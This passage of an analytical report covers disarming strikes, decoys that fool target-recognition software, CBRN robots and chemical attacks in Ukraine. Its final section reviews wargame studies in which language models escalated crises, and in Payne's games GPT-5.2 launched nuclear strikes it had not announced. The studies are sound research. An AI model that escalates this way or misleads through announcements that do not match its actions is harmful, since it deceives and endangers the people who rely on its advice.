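The nuclear programme was also harder to destroy than the radars. The United States dropped bunker-busting bombs, but an early American intelligence assessment reported by Fortune (2025) found that Iran had moved some of its highly enriched uranium beforehand and that the underground halls at Fordo had survived. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in November that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities had still failed. An attack that leaves the material intact may give the target a stronger reason to build a weapon.

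CSIS argues that hiding drones in place before an attack can cut the defender's warning from hours or days to minutes. A government that has seen both operations may suspect that any truck near an air base holds drones, and can't easily rule this out. The suspicion could raise its estimate of *q* even when no drones are there. However, although a drone with a small explosive charge can burn a parked bomber or disable a radar, it can't break open a missile silo or reach a submarine at sea.

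### The hunt for Iran's launchers

The best recent evidence about mobile launchers also comes from the fighting with Iran. Campaigns against Iraqi launchers in 1991 and 2003 had limited results. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, quotes the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann as saying that Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first to hit large numbers of launchers from the air.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger campaign, as CSIS's *Epic Fury* (2026) recounts. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that slow surveillance aircraft circled over known missile bases and jets or armed drones attacked when something moved. Iran hid its launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges. According to the Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), a crew that left cover to fire had only minutes to escape the drones and satellites above.

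In mid-March Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's missile launchers. That estimate had hardly changed in a week of heavy bombing, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). After five weeks, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that American intelligence believed roughly half were intact. The figures may differ because the American count might include launchers trapped underground.

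Even on the Israeli figure, the chance of destroying all of any 20 launchers would be about one in 3,300. The attackers had weeks to search and had already disabled most of Iran's air defences, and they would have neither advantage in a surprise attack on Russia or China. But they didn't need to destroy every launcher in Iran. The hunt could still reduce the number of missiles that reached their targets, because crews that are afraid to leave their tunnels don't fire. That reduction is useful against conventional missiles but would be far from enough against nuclear ones.

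CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* nevertheless describes the Ukrainian and Israeli operations as a warning for China. It argues that China's nuclear forces will be more vulnerable to a disarming strike in the near term than one would expect from the number of its weapons.

### Decoys, disguise and deception

The side that is hiding can also improve its methods, often cheaply. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that scholars have vastly underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track because they assume crews will operate them badly. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, finds that radar satellites are vulnerable to countermeasures that are cheap or that armies already have. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, mentions nets over roads and decoy vehicles. Winter-Levy adds that driving faster makes a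 launcher harder to hit.

If the owner of 20 launchers builds nine convincing decoys for each, an attacker faces 200 targets. An attacker that can hit only 100 of them, and can't tell which are real, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every launcher.

Making the real launchers look ordinary may work even better. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a launcher disguised as a common lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. Its escorts or radio traffic might still reveal such a launcher. But generative AI could produce many realistic false transmissions, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap. A navy could similarly play recordings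 of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

The hider can also attack the recognition software. Tiny image changes that fool one program often fool others, including programs whose workings the hider has never seen. In 2020 one team defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such changes. Most of this work used digital images, and disguising a real launcher from several kinds of sensor at once would be much harder. Fetter and Sankaran also note that nobody has found a defence or an attack that always works. That uncertainty probably helps the hider, who only has to create doubt because the other side needs to be confident before it strikes. However, leaders who trust faulty software may not feel that doubt.

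A war may not leave enough time to correct mistakes, and an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to get everything right the first time. In 1991, Iraqi missiles confused the Patriot system by breaking up as they fell, and engineers needed to make eleven software changes before it worked against them.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s if one country gets far enough ahead in AI. The possibility deserves attention because AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected. But the attacker would also have to build and deploy the sensors, weapons and interceptors, which would take years. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect rivals to respond in that time, and many of the countermeasures don't require advanced AI.

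A temporary advantage is more plausible than a permanent one. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It never tracked enough of them to make a disarming strike possible, and the Soviet Union eventually built quieter ones.

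## Operating in contaminated areas without people

An attempt to destroy an enemy's weapons of mass destruction may miss some of them. If the enemy uses those, the defender may have to fight on ground covered with toxic chemicals or radioactive fallout. Robots can do some of the work that makes crossing such ground slow and dangerous. If they do it well, an attacker gains less from contaminating an area and may decide not to. Robots could also make leaders less afraid of a war in which somebody uses these weapons.

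### How contamination slows an army

Soldiers who expect a chemical attack put on a charcoal-lined suit, overboots, gloves, and a mask with a hood. The suit keeps chemicals out, but it stops sweat from evaporating, so the body cannot cool itself. In *The Effects of Metabolic Work Rate and Ambient Environment*, volunteers wearing both chemical protection and bomb-disposal armour could keep up the hardest pace for about 20 minutes in the mildest conditions and 15 in the hottest. Chemical suits alone are lighter, but troops wearing them can still be exhausted within an hour by hard work in hot weather.

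Protective suits slow people down even in cool weather. *The Effects of Wearing Protective Chemical Warfare Combat Clothing on Human Performance* (Taylor and Orlansky, 1991) reviews American trials from the 1980s. In one large exercise, battles lasted 82% longer when troops fought in protective gear, and the attackers' losses rose from 2.40 to 3.99 for every defender killed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operational Use and Limitations*, which covers the equipment used in the 1991 Gulf War, collects other results from Army field exercises.

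| Activity | Effect of full protective gear |
|---|---|
| Tasks that need nimble fingers | Take 1.5 to 3 times as long |
| Completing an attack | Takes twice as long and nearly twice as many soldiers |
| Rifle shooting | 15–19% less accurate |
| Shots fired at one's own side | Rise from 5% to almost 20% |
| Radio and spoken communication | About half as effective |
| Repairing weapons | Takes up to 70% longer |
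| Noticing that the platoon leader is a casualty | Takes four times as long |

These figures come from old suits. *The Army is testing out slightly less miserable CBRN gear* (Hauptman, 2022) reports that the Army was testing newer ones that year. Taylor and Orlansky also criticized many of the trials for having too few people or no proper baseline. They found that practice in the suits could restore much of the lost performance if heat was not a problem, and one study found a clear improvement after only two days. Nevertheless, the US Army has made its CBRN training optional, according to *The US Army is seeking autonomous drones to clean up chemical weapons* (Army Times, 2026).

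Troops also lose time working out whether they still need the suits. In the Gulf War, units without a sensitive detector had one or two soldiers hold their breath and take off their masks for 15 seconds with their eyes open, while others watched for their pupils to shrink, a sign of nerve agent. If nothing happened, the same soldiers unmasked again and breathed normally for five minutes before everyone else took off their masks. Commanders often had to guess. After the first day of the ground war, one Marine division took off its protective gear, while the division next to it kept some on throughout the offensive.

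Washing vehicles takes the longest. *Soldiers test drive autonomous equipment decontamination system at MSPIX 24* (Feeney, 2024) reports that a team of 20 to 30 soldiers in full gear needs 45 to 60 minutes, more than 500 gallons of water and 50 gallons of decontaminant to wash each vehicle. At that rate, one team would need 10.5 to 14 hours and more than 7,000 gallons of water to wash 14 tanks, about the number in an American tank company. The team would have to work close to where the contamination happened, possibly under fire.

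### Drones that look for the hazard

The US Army's main programme for sending machines ahead of its troops, CBRN Sensor Integration on Robotic Platforms (CSIRP), puts detectors on drones and ground robots. *Autonomy in Action* (Nino, 2025), an Army article, gives the example of a missile that lands near a platoon and releases a chemical agent. The platoon leader sends up a SkyRaider drone, which finds its own way through the area and marks the hazard on a digital map so the platoon can go round it. A vehicle that never touches the chemical does not need washing, so good maps may save more time than faster cleaning.

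The engineering company Draper is writing software that lets several drones divide up a search and direct robots on the ground. A human operator can redirect them or abort the mission, according to Draper's *CBRN Sensor Integrated on Robotics Platform (CSIRP)*. The company was due to deliver mature prototypes for government testing in 2026.

The drones themselves are further along. In June 2026, Teledyne FLIR Defense (2026) announced an $11.2 million contract for more than 45 drone kits, or roughly $250,000 each. Army Technology reported that deliveries would start in the second quarter of the year. None of these announcements includes a rate of missed chemicals or false alarms, which a commander would most want to know before telling people to take off their masks.

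In *Developing CBRN Situational Understanding for Decision Support*, Samuels, an Army research chemist, describes a 2018 outdoor trial in which radar directed an imaging sensor to a cloud of a harmless stand-in chemical, which the sensor identified from several kilometres away. Samuels wants to combine such sensors with cheap drones that fly into a cloud and either identify it or bring back a sample. The trial supports the sensor part of this plan, but the sensor had to capture the moment of release, so it would be less useful against an unexpected cloud.

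The Army has also fitted new sensors to the Stryker, a crewed armoured vehicle that tows an uncrewed ground vehicle with the same sensors and launches small drones, according to *Stryker Nuclear Biological Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle (NBCRV) Sensor Suite Upgrade (SSU)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). DOT&E's later *NBCRV SSU* adds that when one of the vehicle's sensors detects a cloud that could contain biological agents, the unit can send a drone to check for them and collect samples.

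### Robots that wash vehicles

Robotic washing is less advanced than robotic detection. The Army's prototype is a ground robot with a camera and a mechanical arm. It circles a vehicle, maps the contaminated spots and sprays decontaminant only on those, which saves time and liquid. In May 2024 four soldiers tried it for four days at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri. They liked being far from the danger, but the robot had trouble with oddly shaped vehicles and hard-to-reach surfaces, and they asked for a manual override in case the arm missed a spot.

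Defence Blog's *US Army tests robotic decontamination system* reports that the robot has also washed a stand-in chemical off a vehicle at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A larger machine for airstrips and shipyards had its first soldier trial in May 2025. Soldiers steered it by remote control, and it sprayed plain water (Martin, 2025, *DEVCOM CBC Assists in Showcasing Autonomous Decontamination at MSPIX 2025*). The published accounts of these trials do not give the time per vehicle or the amount of chemical left behind, so readers cannot compare the results with the manual method, which takes 45 to 60 minutes.

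The Army now wants a fieldable version, the Autonomous Decontamination System, which would let a squad do the decontamination work of a platoon (three or four squads). Nino wrote in December 2025 that autonomous systems already "provide a decisive warfighter advantage" by detecting hazards and decontaminating. A month later, in its *Request for Information* (2026), the U.S. Army asked companies whether they had any suitable technology, including items still in development, and how it would survive an electromagnetic pulse. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a January 2026 order for the system worth up to $2.18 million over 27 months and a second order to another developer for up to $2.25 million. Stratom (2026), a Colorado robotics company, also announced a development contract in April. An army fighting through contamination in December 2026 would still do nearly all its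 washing by hand.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The longest experience with robots in contaminated areas comes from nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet engineers sent remote-controlled machines onto the roofs to push radioactive graphite back into the ruined reactor. Some did useful work, but radiation disabled the electronics of others, and rubble trapped several. More than 3,000 men, nicknamed "bio-robots", finished the job with shovels, many working shifts of two minutes or less.

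Radiation damages a chip by leaving electric charge in its insulating layers, until its switches stop working properly. Camera sensors are particularly vulnerable. In February 2017 a cleaning robot inside Fukushima's second reactor had to turn back after about two hours because its camera was failing. The plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated the radiation at up to 650 sieverts an hour. The robot was built to withstand a total of about 1,000 sieverts, which it would have reached in just over an hour and a half at that rate. TEPCO later revised some of its readings from that reactor downwards.

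Radiation on a battlefield would usually damage electronics much less than radiation from a reactor accident. A dose of around five sieverts kills about half of the people who receive it and are not treated, while ordinary electronics often survive ten times as much or more. Fallout that would kill a crew could therefore leave their drone working. However, a nuclear explosion can also destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which reactor accidents do not produce.

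Communications failed at Fukushima as well. Thick concrete blocked radio signals, so engineers controlled some robots by cable. In October 2011, the cable of a Japanese robot called Quince snagged inside a reactor building, and the robot got stuck there. In a war, jamming could also cut a drone off from its operator. Nino says that the SkyRaider can finish a programmed mission after losing its link or its satellite navigation. Without the link, however, the platoon would have to wait for the drone to return with its map, and nobody could call it off in the meantime.

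A robot that enters a contaminated area comes out contaminated. Someone has to wash it, leave it behind, or send another robot to clean it, and few units would want to throw away a $250,000 drone after every flight. The Army is working on very small sensors that are cheap enough to discard. *DEVCOM CBC innovates and integrates through autonomous technologies* (Rodeheaver, 2024) reports that a robotic dog laid some of them out in a demonstration in April 2024.

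The robots at Fukushima have kept people out of areas with lethal radiation, but the work has still been slow. TEPCO retrieved its first piece of melted fuel in November 2024, more than 13 years after the accident. It weighed less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes. Armies would rarely need to do anything so difficult, but they also could not spend years planning each move.

### When contamination stops paying

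Robots could deter an attack by denial if they made contamination less useful to the attacker. Suppose contaminating an airbase or a road is worth 10 to an attacker, because the defender loses tempo, meaning the pace at which it can operate. Suppose also that the attacker expects punishment to cost 6. The attack is then worth making. If robots restore a share *r* of the lost tempo, the attacker gains only 10(1 − *r*), and the attack no longer pays when

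10(1 − *r*) < 6, or *r* > 0.4

The older trial results give a rough idea of how hard it would be to recover 40% of the lost time. For a company with 14 tanks and an operation that normally lasts ten hours, protective suits would add about eight hours if they made every task take 82% longer. Washing every tank would add another 10.5 to 14 hours. To recover 40% of the total delay, robots would have to cut the washing time by 63% to 71%.

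The Army's goal would be just about enough. If each squad could do a platoon's work, a platoon that spread its squads over three or four sets of robots could wash vehicles three or four times as fast. But the Army also describes the system as a way to reduce manpower. If it used one squad and sent the others elsewhere, the washing would take as long as before and *r* would stay close to zero. (Real units would not wash everything before moving on, and drones that helped them avoid the chemical would raise *r* in a way this example leaves out.)

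No published experiment or wargame appears to have tested whether CBRN robots deter anybody. Samuels writes that continuous monitoring "can provide a deterrent effect" but does not test this. Some historical evidence bears on whether protective equipment in general deters chemical attacks. Iraq used chemical weapons repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s, when many Iranian soldiers had poor protection or none. It did not use them in 1991 against an American-led coalition that had suits, masks and detectors. But the United States had also threatened Iraq with severe retaliation, and the ground war lasted only 100 hours, so it is impossible to say how much this equipment contributed.

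### Where denial fails

Part of the 10 may come from terror or political shock rather than from slowing the enemy, and clean tanks do not reduce those effects. The table shows how much tempo the robots would then have to restore if the expected punishment stays at 6.

| Value of terror or political shock | Value of lost tempo | Share of tempo that robots must restore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40% |
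| 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | No amount is enough |

Civilians are usually easier targets for chemical weapons than soldiers are, because they have no protective suits or decontamination units. The sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in August 2013 killed hundreds of people, and robots that kept a nearby army moving would not have protected them.

Punishment may also shrink along with the damage. Governments tend to retaliate less when an attack kills few of their people, as Israel did after the Iranian attack of April 2024. If robots cut both the attacker's gain and the expected punishment by the same share, the attacker gains 10(1 − *r*) and expects to lose 6(1 − *r*), so attacking remains worthwhile however good the robots are. If punishment falls only half as fast as the gain, *r* has to exceed 57% instead of 40% to deter the attack. A government that relies on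 robots for denial therefore has to convince opponents that it would punish even an attack that had largely failed. It also has to let them know about the robots, which if kept secret would deter no better than the secret Perimeter system did.

### A force that can carry on

Better protection might instead make chemical or nuclear attacks more likely. Leaders who think their army can cope with contamination may take a risk they would otherwise avoid, such as advancing deep into the territory of a state that has these weapons. Suppose an attack would do their side 100 units of harm without robots and 60 with robots. If their bolder policy raises the chance of an attack from 10% to 20%, their average harm rises from 10 units to 12, although each attack does less harm.

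An army protected against chemical weapons also has less to lose by using them first, because its own soldiers can cross the ground it has contaminated. During the Cold War, many Western analysts saw the Soviet army's large force of chemical-defence troops as a sign that it was preparing to wage chemical war. The Soviet government could reply that the troops were there to help it survive a chemical attack. An army would need the same suits, detectors and washing stations for either purpose, and the same robots, so other states could not infer its intentions from the equipment alone.

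This danger is only theoretical so far. India and Pakistan showed similar confidence in 2025, but neither was relying on protection against contamination. American forces have had good protective gear for decades without returning to chemical weapons. The United States has renounced these weapons and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. For a government bound by such a commitment, the more likely problem is that it accepts a greater risk of being attacked.

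### Guardian Tiger III

The same disagreement appears in the debate about limited nuclear attacks, in which a state fires one or a few nuclear weapons at military targets to make its enemy stop. *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, argues that the United States and its allies must be ready to keep fighting after such an attack, with conventional and nuclear forces working together. This applies deterrence by denial to a whole war, since North Korea has less reason to attack if it expects them to carry on regardless.

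The report draws on a three-day exercise, Guardian Tiger III, with more than 100 participants from seven countries, mostly officials and military personnel. It was set in 2032, in a war that North Korea did not appear to be winning. In the first turn, a North Korean autonomous torpedo sank a South Korean warship with an underwater nuclear explosion. The allies responded by destroying the Kim family's villa complex at Wonsan with conventional weapons. They thought this was measured, but the team playing North Korea found it more escalatory than a nuclear strike on a ship or port would have been.

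North Korea then set off a thermonuclear weapon over a disputed island, and in the third turn it disabled the American airbase at Osan with a small nuclear warhead fired among many missiles and drones. The allies answered with a limited conventional and nuclear strike and an ultimatum. North Korea destroyed aircraft at a second base, Kunsan, with several more nuclear weapons, then rejected the ultimatum. American and South Korean forces attacked North Korea's nuclear command system and ended up fighting Chinese forces as well. North Korea's pre-planned retaliation ended the exercise.

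The organisers designed the scenario to give North Korea a reason for a nuclear attack at the start of every turn, so the exercise could not show whether better preparation would have deterred one. The exercise also did not test CBRN robots, which the report does not mention.

The warhead over Osan left very little fallout, but the base still stopped working, which suggests that robots for contaminated areas would matter least when an attack causes little contamination. Garlauskas and colleagues also conclude that the psychological and political effects of a limited nuclear attack can far exceed the damage and the contamination. If they are right, robots cannot reduce most of the attacker's gain, as in the lower rows of the table. Telling the public beforehand what fallout does and how to shelter from it might achieve more than washing tanks faster.

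Participants generally neglected damage limitation and disaster response. They spent most of their time deciding how to respond to the last nuclear attack and had little left to prepare for the next. The report attributes this to cognitive biases, such as a preference for quick results. Those biases may have played a part, but each half-day turn began with a new nuclear attack, which would also have pushed participants towards retaliation. Equipment and plans that aren't ready before the first explosion probably won't be ready by the second, and a robot that can't be deployed without a senior official's decision could sit unused.

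A workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in February 2026 had more mixed findings on fighting conventionally. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes a wargame in which Russia uses four nuclear weapons against NATO. Specialists playing Russia thought the worst outcome for Russia was that NATO would keep fighting conventionally, because this would wear down Russian forces without the dramatic escalation that might split the alliance. But the decision to respond only with conventional weapons also encouraged Russia's counterparts in Asia to take more risks. By the end of the game, China had invaded Taiwan and sunk an American aircraft carrier with nuclear weapons.

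The two findings are consistent if Russia and China were judging different things. Russia faced an army that could keep fighting, while China was judging from a distance whether the United States would ever use nuclear weapons. Robots that help an army work through fallout are relevant to Russia's concern. They do not make US nuclear use seem more likely to an opponent in China's position, and might make it seem less likely if that opponent sees the robots as a way to avoid a nuclear reply.

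### Accidents, false claims and samples

Quick sampling could prevent a government from retaliating for a chemical attack that never took place. Shelling can burst a tank at a chemical plant, and soldiers who see a coloured cloud may think the enemy has used gas. In May 2022 an explosion at a plant in Sievierodonetsk, in eastern Ukraine, released a cloud of nitric acid, and each side blamed the other. A drone could have identified the acid within minutes and mapped the cloud to trace it back to the tank. That would have ruled out a gas attack, though it would not have established whose weapon hit the plant.

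Governments often act before inspectors have any samples. After a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France launched missiles at Syrian sites on 14 April. International inspectors reached the scene a week later. They concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used chlorine as a weapon, so waiting for their findings would not have cleared Syria. But the three governments had to rely on their own intelligence, and they would have learned of any mistake only after the strikes.

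Sampling has also helped to counter a false claim. On 23 October 2022, Russia's defence minister telephoned several Western counterparts and alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Some Western officials feared that Russia was creating an excuse to escalate. Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visited three sites, took environmental samples and reported by 3 November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. People did this within about eleven days of the allegation, with the cooperation of the government that controlled the sites. Robots would be most useful at sites too dangerous for inspectors.

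A sample can also lead to an attack. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because the CIA had a soil sample that it said contained a chemical used to make nerve agent. The factory's owner denied any link with weapons, and outside experts questioned both the test and the way the CIA had obtained the soil. Several samples, tested in separate laboratories, might have made the evidence clearer. A drone can record where and when it collects each sample, which makes tampering harder, but an opponent has little reason to trust a record from its enemy's drone. Governments would more readily accept results from a neutral body's drones.

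Confirming an attack may escalate a conflict, since uncertainty can give a government an excuse to hold back. In Guardian Tiger III, an underwater explosion left the allies unsure whether a nuclear attack had occurred. An uncrewed boat could have settled the question by checking the water for radioactive material, but the allies might then have felt bound to retaliate more heavily.

Deliberate disease outbreaks are even harder to identify. Samuels notes that genetic sequencing of air and wastewater can reveal an outbreak well before patients reach a clinic. This would help doctors treat people early, but finding a pathogen does not show whether someone released it, and investigating that could take far longer than a crisis lasts.

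### Chemicals dropped from drones in Ukraine

Uncrewed systems also carry toxic chemicals to their targets. Ukraine has reported thousands of Russian attacks with irritant chemicals since 2022, many of them carried out by small drones that dropped chemical grenades into trenches. In November 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, reported that two laboratories had found CS, a riot-control agent, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. Further samples gave the same result in 2025. The treaty allows police to use CS but forbids it as a method of warfare.

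The OPCW confirmed what was in the samples but did not identify who had put it there, which was outside the scope of its visits. The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russia had used riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking chemical. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that this use had become widespread, and the Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths directly to it. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

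The attacks are meant mainly to drive soldiers out of their trenches, where ordinary weapons can hit them. This is close to an ideal case for deterrence by denial, because nearly all the gain is military and a soldier who gets a mask on in time can stay in the trench. Ukraine has issued masks, but the attacks have continued. Either the protection restores too little of the soldiers' ability to hold their positions, or Russia expects so little punishment that even a small gain is worth having. If the expected punishment were 1 instead of 6, *r* would have to exceed 90% to deter the attacks.

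Western governments have imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical-defence troops and their commanders, but have not retaliated militarily. Ukraine went further in December 2024, when its security service killed the head of those troops, Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, with a bomb in Moscow a day after charging him with ordering chemical attacks.

Gas grenades dropped from small drones have probably lowered the threshold for using chemical weapons a little, since each is too small to warrant a major response. They also make it harder to use drones for sampling, because soldiers who have come to expect gas from them will tend to shoot at any small drone that hovers over their trench, including one sent to test for gas.

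## Language models as advisers and players in simulated crises

A language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, can influence a conflict without controlling any weapon, because officials may read what it writes before they decide what to do. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of an officer at US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter Russia.

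If the officer asks for a summary, the model may omit that the same units exercise there every autumn. If the officer asks how Russia would respond to an American deployment, a wrong prediction could make a risky move look safe. If the officer asks for a ranked list of options, a commander will probably concentrate on the top few and may never consider one that the model left out. The same tasks could also calm a crisis, for instance if the model mentioned the annual exercise and the officer had missed it. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 showed that an error in a model-written document can reach military planning.

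Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists American defence contracts for language models in planning and analysis. The Pentagon awarded one of these, Thunderforge, in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. It is meant to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. Other contracts cover intelligence summaries and the analysis of adversaries. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*), but a language model could still influence what those people read.

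### Building a crisis out of text

To study how a model behaves in a crisis, researchers write a prompt that assigns it a country, describes the situation and lists the available actions. A program records the model's choice, works out the consequences and puts them in the next prompt. Each action has a score, so the researchers can measure how far the crisis escalated.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built an influential early crisis simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, a single model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Runs started from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Peaceful actions had escalation scores as low as −2 and nuclear attacks scored 60, so one nuclear attack cancelled out 30 of the most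 peaceful actions.

According to Elbaum and Panter, all five models escalated early in the game and engaged in arms races. In rare cases these arms races ended in nuclear use, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that would have predicted it. GPT-4-Base was the worst. It was the only model without further training on human ratings of its answers, a method companies use to make models more helpful and less harmful.

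The five models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, are now obsolete. The study also had no human players, so it could not show whether people given the same menu and scenario would have done better.

### Models and experts in the same game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now obsolete. The teams and the models played the same game separately.

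In the game, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Players first recommend rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learn that the president has used the weapon and it has misfired, causing casualties among the militia, and they choose how to respond to China. In the computer version, a single model wrote the discussion among all six members of a team and then the team's decisions.

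There were 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. ("About as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could have missed a moderate one.)

The models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese boats when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalating the crisis. This may be because the top priority was to protect American lives.

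The simulated discussions were unconvincing, with a "farcical harmony" in which the imaginary players hardly ever disagreed. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the decisions. A government that used one of these models to forecast a foreign leader's behaviour might therefore have got much the same answer for any leader.

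### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put newer models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. One country had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

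In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, were eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten steps from nuclear signalling to the destruction of cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their numerical values.

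Payne also built in accidents. Once a side had reached the nuclear rungs, each action had a 5–15% chance of being one to three rungs higher than the one the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident was told it was accidental. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
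| Reached "strategic nuclear threat" or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the rung of the escalation ladder for limited nuclear use, or a higher one. Payne describes all of these as games with tactical nuclear use. That may be a slight overstatement, because two of the higher rungs are a threat against cities and a final warning, and a side could jump to either without having used a nuclear weapon.

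All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately, in the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back off. After a model chose limited nuclear use or a more escalatory action, its opponent de-escalated in the next turn only four times out of 28.

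Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which reached the rung for limited nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest for mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a nuclear weapon and won. Its earlier restraint also misled its opponents. On the last turn of another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes.

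The two sets of games also differed in their scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. The games without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts in power. The games with a deadline included one scenario in which the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another in which defeat means the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". A model that uses nuclear weapons in these scenarios may be responding to the deadline, the threat or wording that sounds like an instruction. Running the same scenarios with and without a time limit would separate the effect of the deadline from the other two.

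Even the first-strike scenario did not always lead to an immediate attack. In one game Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the intelligence about the coming attack might be wrong. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had similar doubts about a missile warning in 1983.

### Why no model conceded anything

No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest option they chose was returning to starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7%. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but they never accommodated the opponent or withdrew beyond their original lines.

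The rules of Payne's game explain much of this. Territory shifted towards whichever side had chosen the higher rung, and a lead of five points won the game. A game could end in conquest, surrender or mutual destruction, or when time ran out, but not in an agreement. In 1962 Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. The game had no way to reward such a deal, and several scenarios included a warning that a player who backed down would lose its allies or invite new challenges.

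But the rules do not fully explain why the models avoided concessions. On the hidden scale, which went up to 1,000, the smallest concession was worth −5 and the return to starting positions was worth 0. The models chose to return to starting positions 45 times and never chose the smallest concession, though the difference in territory would have been tiny. The word "concession" may have made them less likely to choose it. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

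The game also gives limited evidence about signalling. An opponent saw each announcement only afterwards, next to the action taken, so a warning could not influence the move it accompanied. Payne counts an announcement as honest if the action was within 50 points of it. A country that announced a large military exercise (40 points) and then launched a full-scale assault (80 points) would therefore count as honest. Payne's finding that Claude was reliable at low levels of conflict and exceeded its announcements at high ones thus depends partly on how many points separate the rungs.

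Payne calls the rates of nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game, since wargame players do not face real consequences. The officials and officers who played the allies in Guardian Tiger III also used nuclear weapons, although they did so after a North Korean nuclear attack that the organisers had scripted.

### When escalation does not pay

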